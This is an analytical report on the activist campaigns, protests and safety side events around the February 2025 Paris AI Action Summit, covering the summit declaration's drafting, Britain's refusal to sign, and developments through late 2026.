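Hiatus was a campaign launched for the summit rather than a gathering. On 6 February, Le Monde's *L’intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025) presented the views of more than twenty member organisations, including the online civil liberties group La Quadrature du Net and the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The signatories named in Hiatus' *AI against human, social and environmental rights* (2025) also include leaders of the Solidaires union federation, the teachers' union SNES-FSU, the anti-globalisation group Attac and the farmers' organisation L'Atelier Paysan. Solidaires connects the coalition to the counter-summit, where El Kettani's union spoke.

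The founding manifesto, which appears in English as La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World*, argues that only multinationals can assemble the data, capital and computing power that large AI systems need. In the coalition's view, the chips and data centres for these systems require more mining, water and energy, and the workers who build and maintain them, particularly in poorer countries, are exploited. The coalition also argues that AI takes skills away from workers in offices, farms and the arts, gives managers more control, and goes together with austerity in public services. It accepts that some applications might serve the public, but demands "democratic control over this technology and a drastic limitation of its uses".

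The coalition also called Europe's attempt to catch up with the United States and China absurd, arguing that the race was probably already lost. This is hard to reconcile with the manifesto's complaint that AI makes public administrations more dependent on outside technology. A government that wants to use AI but depend less on American companies has a reason to pay for European models, even if they are not the best. The coalition's answer would presumably be to use much less AI, but it did not list the uses it wanted to end or say who should decide.

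In *Faut-il critiquer l'IA ?*, Bortzmeyer (2025) generally agrees with the organisations that signed the manifesto, but thinks they misdirected their criticism by giving AI too large a role. Larizza's complaint illustrates the problem, because a government could ban chatbots from its employment service and still leave it short of staff.

Some opponents preferred direct action. On the morning of Friday 7 February, students blocked a Condorcet campus building used by the EHESS, a graduate school of social sciences. According to their group, AGAIP (2025), they wanted to stop classes that celebrated technological development and to start a debate about the dangers of AI.

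### PauseAI's call to 18 cities

PauseAI is concerned with AI systems that do not exist yet. Its *Next International Protest* called for demonstrations between 7 and 11 February in 18 cities, including Paris, London, New York, Kinshasa and Melbourne. Details for two of the cities, Milan and Zürich, were still to come. Nobody has published a reliable count of turnout in Paris or elsewhere.

The protesters wanted safety to be the main subject of the summit, and a petition to the organisers and national delegations made the same demand. The protesters also asked governments to start work on treaties to limit serious and existential risks from AI, and on international bodies to enforce them. In an update to the petition's signatories, Vinje (2025) explained that the movement wanted to pause development of advanced general-purpose systems until people know how to build them safely and govern them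 for everyone's benefit.

The plan depends on a treaty because a company or country that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. Each might accept a pause if it could be sure that the others had stopped too. The treaty would therefore have to define the systems it covers and provide a way to detect cheating. A limit on the computing power used in training would be the simplest definition, but it would have the same weakness as the EU's threshold. The condition for ending the pause is even less clear. Scientists have no agreed test for knowing how to build such a system safely, so critics can reasonably fear that a pause would never end. PauseAI's supporters can answer that nobody should build the system without such a test. The two sides mainly disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and Bouverot had said that she saw no evidence of that risk.

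The protesters wanted to influence people in power, both at the summit and in their own countries. PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)* described the goal as persuading the few influential people at the summit to be "the adults in the room". In Melbourne, protesters planned to urge the Australian government to help freeze advances in AI, according to Swan (2025). In Westminster Extra's *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*, a British campaigner said he wanted London to lead on safety because it had the world's biggest safety institute. His group had begun almost two years earlier, when two campaigners handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies at a table outside Google DeepMind's headquarters.

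The French branch, Pause IA, had hoped to reach officials more directly. Its *Presentation Document* proposed a day-long conference in Paris on 8 or 9 February for more than 200 people. It listed political decision-makers first among the intended guests and included a draft treaty on the programme. It is not known whether the conference took place.

### Two objections and two remedies

A pause on training would have changed very little for the speakers at the Théâtre de la Concorde. France Travail could have kept using its existing models, and the post office's bank could have kept Lucy. Conversely, Hiatus could have won strict limits on AI in French schools and welfare offices while an American company trained a far more powerful model. Restricting new data centres is the clearest example of a measure that could serve both camps, since developers need them to train frontier models and companies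 need them to run everyday chatbots.

The camps also disagreed about what AI is. PauseAI takes seriously the claim that companies may soon build systems more capable than people. Hiatus treats talk of a revolutionary technology as part of the sales pitch. Sadin is somewhere between them, because he too believes generative AI marks a break in human history. He fears that the systems will do exactly what their makers intend, and that people will stop writing, judging and creating for themselves.

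PauseAI and the counter-summit's participants also had different complaints about the official summit. PauseAI noted that the agenda covered work, culture and the public interest but left little time for safety. Unions and artists came to the counter-summit because of those same three subjects, and complained that the official summit addressed the subjects as a promoter of AI.

Both camps nevertheless thought that governments were letting competition between companies and countries determine how fast AI developed, and both wanted the public to act before AI became too entrenched to change. Sadin wrote that responsible people do not wait until the house is burning down to shout "Fire!"

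Critics of AI's present harms got more of a hearing inside the Grand Palais. *'Engine of inequality'* (Milmo, 2025) reports that Bouverot called AI's environmental course unsustainable in her opening speech. Christy Hoffman, who leads the international union federation UNI Global Union, also spoke there. Her prepared remarks, quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), called an inclusive transition "possible but far from guaranteed". Müller and Spielkamp, who represented the campaign group AlgorithmWatch at the summit, concluded in *AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) that the sustainability of AI was on the international agenda to stay. Hoffman and Bouverot were asking for AI to develop differently, whereas Hiatus wanted much less of it. On the day of the counter-summit, President Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in AI.

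### What followed in 2025 and 2026

The counter-summit got better press coverage in France than PauseAI's protests, partly because its theatre was a few minutes' walk from hundreds of reporters. Hiatus also attracted attention abroad, and heise's *France* summarised its manifesto for German readers. Coverage of PauseAI came mostly from newspapers in the other cities where it called protests.

The counter-summit and protests are not known to have led to a parliamentary question. Before the summit, the foreign affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale held a hearing on the event with a director of Google France, a foreign ministry adviser and Bouverot, but no opponents. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2025) records a debate on France's AI strategy on 4 March, which has no known link to the protests. The clearest party support came from Ensemble!, a small left-wing movement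 unrelated to Macron's alliance of the same name. Its website reprinted the Hiatus manifesto in a post by jmfouquer (2025), *Pour résister à l’IA et son monde !*.

Hiatus had promised joint actions to turn its manifesto into policy, and La Quadrature du Net made resisting AI a new priority for 2025 in *It's not AI, it's state-of-the-art exploitation*. No change in law is known to have resulted. Sadin told Libération (2025) in October that the day of his own event had been intense but that the excitement had then gone flat, like a soufflé. He had therefore ended his new book with seven demands and seven kinds of action, and he gave the public two or three years to use them.

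In the same interview, Sadin argued that AI would break the pattern in which new technology destroys some jobs and creates others. He said that more than 70 per cent of the world's jobs are in services, and that workers replaced there would have no further sector to move into. His figure is about right for rich countries, but services employ only about half of all workers worldwide. New jobs could also appear within services, as they have before, though Sadin would answer that AI can learn those too.

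A leading AI developer later argued for a pause too, for reasons that had little to do with the protests. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a worldwide system through which companies could agree to slow or suspend development without fearing that a rival would pull ahead, according to franceinfo's *Anthropic, l'un des fleurons de l'intelligence artificielle, suggère à ses rivaux* (2026). PauseAI had wanted a treaty for much the same reason.

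Some French sceptics began to have doubts. Noyon (2026), in *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, describes the usual criticism that talk of extinction distracts from real problems such as a financial bubble, the loss of skills at work and the carbon emissions of data centres. He counts himself among the sceptics but admits that he had started to doubt whether they were right to dismiss the danger. He compares the dispute to one about the climate a decade ago, when critics accused those who predicted collapse of exaggerating. More measured accounts took over, but the possibility of catastrophe returned in the form of tipping points.

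The two camps were still campaigning separately in Paris in November 2026. On the 5th, the Paris-region branch of the environmental movement Les Soulèvements de la Terre held an evening against AI at a circus venue, as part of two European days of action against data centres. The programme in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Penser Demain #3. Résister à l’IA-bsurde* covered mining, the exploitation of workers, farming and military uses, but not loss of control. Pause IA and the group Stop The AI Race called a march for the 14th from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy and on to the Trocadéro, where the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Boero (2026) announced the march on the technology site Clubic in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*.

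According to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, the organisers wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet in China the following week, to agree to stop the AI arms race. They planned marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington for the same day. Both groups of Paris organisers advertised on the same activist calendar, and neither mentioned the other's event.

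## Who attended and what reached governments

The safety wording in the declaration that leaders signed at the Paris summit had been written by 30 January, a week before the first of the surrounding events. Those events could still reach governments through the officials who took part. Few of the officials known to have spoken were ministers, and many already worked on AI safety.

### Who spoke and who listened

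The third column of the table covers officials who spoke or whom the organisers had announced, but not people who came only to listen.

| Event (February 2025) | Admission and size | Officials on the programme | Output | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IASEAI conference, 6–7 | Statement of interest, plus livestream; total unclear | Cormann (OECD, announced), Gill (UN), Hilton (British institute) | Ten-point call to action | Second conference held; no known government response to the call |
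| Thresholds panel, 7 | In person; size unknown | Leung (British institute), Brauner (EU AI Office) | Summary and open questions | No common thresholds known |
| Launch of OECD reporting framework, 7 | Livestream; size unknown | Chappaz (France) and a Japanese vice-minister, both expected | Reporting framework | 44 organisations had reported |
| AI Safety Connect, 9 | Invitation; size unknown | None known | GRASP database | Upkeep of GRASP unclear; later meetings drew ministers |
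| Paris AI Security Forum, 9 | Application; about 200 people | Davies and Ghanem (British institute), Dalrymple (ARIA) | Recordings | Later forum in Las Vegas |
| Tony Blair Institute forum, probably 10 | Private club; size unknown | Kyle (Britain), Teo (Singapore) | None known | None known |
| Counter-summit, 10 | About 30 speakers; no audience figure published | Hidalgo (Paris), announced but unconfirmed | Workers' testimony | No known change in law |
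| CnAISDA launch, 11 | Over 150 registered in person, plus livestream | Hu and Wei, from bodies linked to a Chinese ministry | Association and six-point initiative | Still meeting; no known joint tests |
| OECD meeting on standards, 11 | Invitation; size unknown | Gross (European Commission), Danish and EU diplomats | Recordings | No joint conclusions known |
| Renaissance Numérique roundtable, 11 | Invitation; size unknown | Wong (Singapore's institute), Plonk (OECD) | Written account | None known |
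| The Network's meeting, probably 11–12 | Government institutes; Australia confirmed | All participants represented governments | Report on the ten-language test | Third test and first joint guidance |
| PauseAI protests, 7–11 | Open to anyone; no reliable count | None known | Petition for a treaty | Still campaigning |

No serving minister is among the known speakers at the IASEAI conference, AI Safety Connect, the security forum or CnAISDA's launch. According to McDermid, many current and former ministers attended the Tony Blair Institute's forum, but it covered government and AI in general. Kyle spoke there about both safety and investment in AI Growth Zones. Teo explained how a country can gain from AI that others develop, much as Singapore prospers from shipping without being a major shipbuilder.

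More senior politicians went to side events on other subjects. Ali Knott's slides for a seminar at Victoria University of Wellington, *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, summarise talks by the presidents of the Czech Republic and Estonia. Both worried about the use of AI to disrupt elections, and the Estonian president also wanted better protection for fibre cables. Australia and Malaysia organised an event on AI in the Asia-Pacific region. In New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025), a host of an official side event on trustworthy innovation describes a keynote by Marsha Caddle, Barbados's technology minister.

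About 90 government representatives attended the summit, according to OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit*, so the safety events had plenty of possible guests. Politicians seem to have preferred subjects that already affected their own countries. A minister from a small state can act on election interference at home but has very little influence over how an American company trains its next model.

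There is almost no record of officials who attended without speaking. FAR.AI's *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* lists policymakers and government staff among the people at the security forum but names only speakers and organisers. Knott writes in his slides that he "heard from the US and France" at a workshop on the safety institutes, possibly the panel at the Sorbonne or the one at Rice University's centre. If he means the institutes themselves, the American one took part in Paris, perhaps by video, although Washington had reportedly cancelled its staff's trips.

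A few people accounted for much of the contact with governments. The British institute supplied speakers to the IASEAI conference, the thresholds panel and the security forum. Among ministers, Teo was by far the most active. She presented the Network's joint test in the official programme, spoke at the Tony Blair Institute's forum and, according to Stanford HAI, appeared with Bouverot at a reception on the evening before the summit. She later spoke at AI Safety Connect's meetings in New York and New Delhi. Singapore was clearly interested, but its enthusiasm may make these events look better connected to governments than they were.

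### A declaration drafted before the events

Transformer's *Leaked*, an article in a publication on AI policy, contains a full draft of the summit declaration dated 30 January. The final version is the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Between the two, the drafters:

- filled in the number of countries taking part;
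- listed nine founding members of the platform for public interest AI;
- added a note that the text covers only civil uses of AI;
- added a reference to a UN process on the information society;
- corrected some punctuation and capital letters.

Nothing about safety changed between the draft and the final statement. Its full text gives the subject more room than the list of six priorities suggests, because one paragraph, identical in the draft, is about trust and safety. In it the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. They mention no other risk there.

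The match between the two texts rules out the simplest kind of influence, in which a speaker at one of the events persuades a government and the government gets a sentence changed. The texts cannot show what delegates heard or argued about in private.

Some passages in the signed statement resemble what people asked for that week. CnAISDA wanted the UN to be the central forum for AI safety, with international expert panels to assess risks. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both under the UN. That commitment repeated the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly had already adopted, and the sentence was in the draft twelve days before CnAISDA presented its initiative. The statement also resembles IASEAI's request for global cooperation, for equally ordinary reasons.

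The signatories did not promise any of the more demanding measures requested, whether the binding safety standards IASEAI wanted, a treaty like the one PauseAI proposed, or the strict limits on AI that Hiatus demanded. They also did not mention thresholds, although governments in Seoul had hoped to have threshold proposals to consider before the Paris summit.

At Knott's workshop, speakers complained that the summit should have given more time to the International AI Safety Report and should have had companies present their safety processes for outside criticism. The summit's declaration does not mention the report, which is odd because Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, had publicly praised it less than two weeks earlier. In a UK government press release, she called safety "a crucial foundation for building trust" and saluted Bengio and his team.

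### Britain's refusal to sign

After the wording was fixed, governments could still decide whether to sign. The Future of Life Institute urged them not to, according to CSIS, and Britain refused. Britain's refusal is the only decision at the summit that AI safety campaigners might plausibly claim to have influenced.

The evidence for this claim is thin. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British institute, told Transformer before the summit that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. He thought the new American administration had no interest in signing it, and that if it refused, Britain should strongly consider refusing too. His argument was already public before the first conference opened.

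Accounts of Britain's motives also differ. *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a briefing by the consultancy DGA Group, says that Britain saw the text as a step back from Bletchley. Faisal Lalani, one of New America's three experts, suggests that Britain feared losing American cooperation with its institute. Both concerns may have mattered, and Britain did not need a side event to raise either, because it had hosted the Bletchley summit and worked closely with the American institute.

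### How the content of a side event could reach an agreement

Knott asked in his slides how the content of the side events could "work its way into the agreements signed by the leaders". No organiser or negotiator is known to have answered him directly. Under the organisers' AI Action Summit charter, official daytime side events took place on the day the leaders met, so the papers on their results could inform later work but not the declaration. Renaissance Numérique, for example, published the account of its roundtable on 17 April, more than two months after the summit.

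The French organisers had invited suggestions earlier, which gave groups a better route to influence. Five meetings with civil society drew more than 500 organisations, according to a text that IEU Monitoring (2025) published during summit week, and other groups took part in preparatory events worldwide. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society told Transformer that the planned observatory on AI's use of energy matched recommendations his organisation had received in a consultation before the summit. The match does not prove that the organisers acted on those recommendations, but they arrived while the text could still be changed. An organisation that wanted a sentence on frontier risk needed to take part in those consultations in 2024 and have a government willing to argue for it.

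Some European government officials doubted that summits were the right place for agreements. They told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits and would rather concentrate on existing work at the UN and the Global Partnership on AI. Organisers of side events would then have to follow slower committees all year. Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, also wanted a separate process for security and safety, limited to the most advanced models. He thought that combining these issues with every other question about AI would produce weak results on all of them. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, disagrees and regards the summit series as the best hope for international coordination on safety, despite its limitations.

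Some people at the summit gave a different answer, according to Geopolitechs' account of Chinese attendees' impressions. They thought scientists would need stronger evidence that existential risks were imminent, or already occurring, before they could persuade the public and policymakers. This is sensible advice about persuasion but a poor rule for policy, because a catastrophe that has begun can no longer be prevented. Officials can already check evidence of lesser failures, such as the Network's language test, without waiting for a catastrophe.

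Knott proposes making safety reports, prepared with the institutes, the main business of future summits. He wants politicians to get into technical detail and impose auditable constraints on large companies. But the Paris summit already had such a report, and the host government was not interested in having the leaders discuss it.

### What the official programme did about frontier risk

DGA Group says that the organisers removed AI safety panels from the programme at the last minute and moved a discussion of Bengio's report to a side event. It does not identify the panels. The organisers cannot have removed every safety panel, because one on voluntary commitments, chaired by Audrey Plonk, took place in the Grand Palais. McDermid, who sat on it, found general acceptance that frontier AI developers could learn from experts on the safety of software-intensive systems.

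A speaker in the Grand Palais could still have little access to the leaders. Knott describes the summit as two quite separate events: a meeting of government leaders with company heads and prominent researchers, and a "rather cheesy media event" in a large exhibition hall with a few low-energy panels. If he is right, moving a safety panel out of the hall reduced its publicity more than its access to heads of government.

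The most concrete official step on frontier risk that week came on 7 February, when the British government updated its page on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to say that more organisations had joined. MLex (2025) identified them as the American companies NVIDIA and Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. They brought the total from 16 to 20, and the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. Geopolitechs attributes the change to the summit's organisers and dates it two days before the summit, but the page belongs to the British government and the recorded date is three days before.

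Nobody made a public announcement, and the British technology ministry did not respond to MLex's questions. The companies were promising to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. Three Chinese developers had now made the same promises as OpenAI and Google. The silence is hard to explain, because a host who wanted to show cooperation on safety could have presented these companies publicly.

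The promise has had mixed results. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with published frameworks, including Magic and NVIDIA but not MiniMax or 01.AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, includes MiniMax and 01.AI among six signatories that had yet to publish, along with Zhipu AI, the Chinese company that had signed in Seoul. More Chinese companies had signed since Seoul, but by METR's count none had published a framework under these commitments.

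### Did side events make it easier to leave safety out?

One criticism of the whole week is that the side events helped governments by letting experts discuss catastrophic risk among themselves while leaders spent their time on investment. The best evidence is DGA Group's account of the panel on Bengio's report. The organisers could drop the panel from the main programme without cancelling it because a side event was available. The side events were also cheap for governments, since the charter left all costs to the people who ran them.

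Observers noticed the separation at the time. CSIS wrote that, while companies and investors looked for business, everyone else seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". The Center for AI Policy's delegate likewise found mostly committed people at the IASEAI conference. Overlapping dates made the separation worse, as the official scientific conference was under way at the Institut Polytechnique on the same two days. Knott noticed more opponents of regulation there, including Yann LeCun of Meta, who called AI regulation "medieval". People who wanted to hear both sides had to choose one conference or travel between them across the Paris region.

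The organisers might not have given safety a better place even if the side events had not existed. Bouverot had explained her preference for other subjects in July 2024, and the five tracks reflected it. An unnamed British official complained to DGA Group that 950 of the 1,000 people the French had invited were irrelevant to the challenges of frontier models, which suggests that the organisers had planned a different kind of meeting from the start. Without a side event to go to, Bengio's panel might not have taken place at all.

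### Contacts and lasting organisations

On the more favourable view, the events kept scientists and officials talking when political interest was low, and created organisations that could continue the work. McDermid's week supports the first part. He exchanged ideas with staff from four national safety institutes, people from ARIA, and Matt Clifford, the main author of Britain's AI action plan. He also joined a discussion of international cooperation on safety, held at another Paris venue by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. He wrote that he could not have found such a range of contacts anywhere else.

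The quality of the discussion also impressed Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who saw growing depth and diversity in safety research, with serious attention to present harms. Campos and Touzet, in their RUSI article, thought the side events showed a year's progress in research on managing AI risks, even as political momentum faded at the summit itself. Their judgement carries some weight because they were otherwise scathing about the summit.

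These contacts were mostly with specialists. A researcher who talks to the British institute may improve how it tests models, and the institute can make those changes without a minister's permission. Such a conversation is much less likely to change whether a president wants the tests done or what happens if a model fails them.

The claim that Paris produced lasting organisations depends partly on when they began. IASEAI and the Network both existed before summit week. The G7 had asked in 2024 for what became the OECD's reporting framework, and CnAISDA had a website before its launch. Paris gave all of them publicity and a deadline, but they would probably have carried on without it. AI Safety Connect has the best claim to have started there. Its access to governments also improved the most, though only after it moved its meetings to New York and New Delhi.

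### New Delhi, Geneva and the White House

After the Paris summit, DGA Group understood from senior figures that India intended to put "safety" back in the title of the next one. India called it the AI Impact Summit instead. The safety report still got better treatment in New Delhi in February 2026 than it had in Paris. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) covers an hour-long session on 20 February at which Bengio stressed the need for independent scientific assessment. He said the rapid rise of AI agents that can work for long periods without supervision was a major change since the previous report. Teo discussed the report on a panel with Alondra Nelson and Adam Beaumont, director of the British institute.

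On the same day, AI Safety Connect held its panel with two digital ministers and the head of the OECD. According to Digital Watch, the panel aimed to narrow the "coordination gap" in frontier safety and find steps that governments could take soon, including those of middle powers (countries with some influence but no leading AI developer). So safety had more room in New Delhi and ministers took part, but they came from countries that mostly use models built elsewhere. The 2027 Geneva summit will be a stronger test if the governments that host the leading developers take part in such sessions.

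The American vice-president told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, but by December 2026 his government was setting deadlines for it. Reuters reported that month that six companies had agreed, under a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. SaferAI's panel in Paris had discussed audits nineteen months before the accord, but that is not evidence that the panel led to it.
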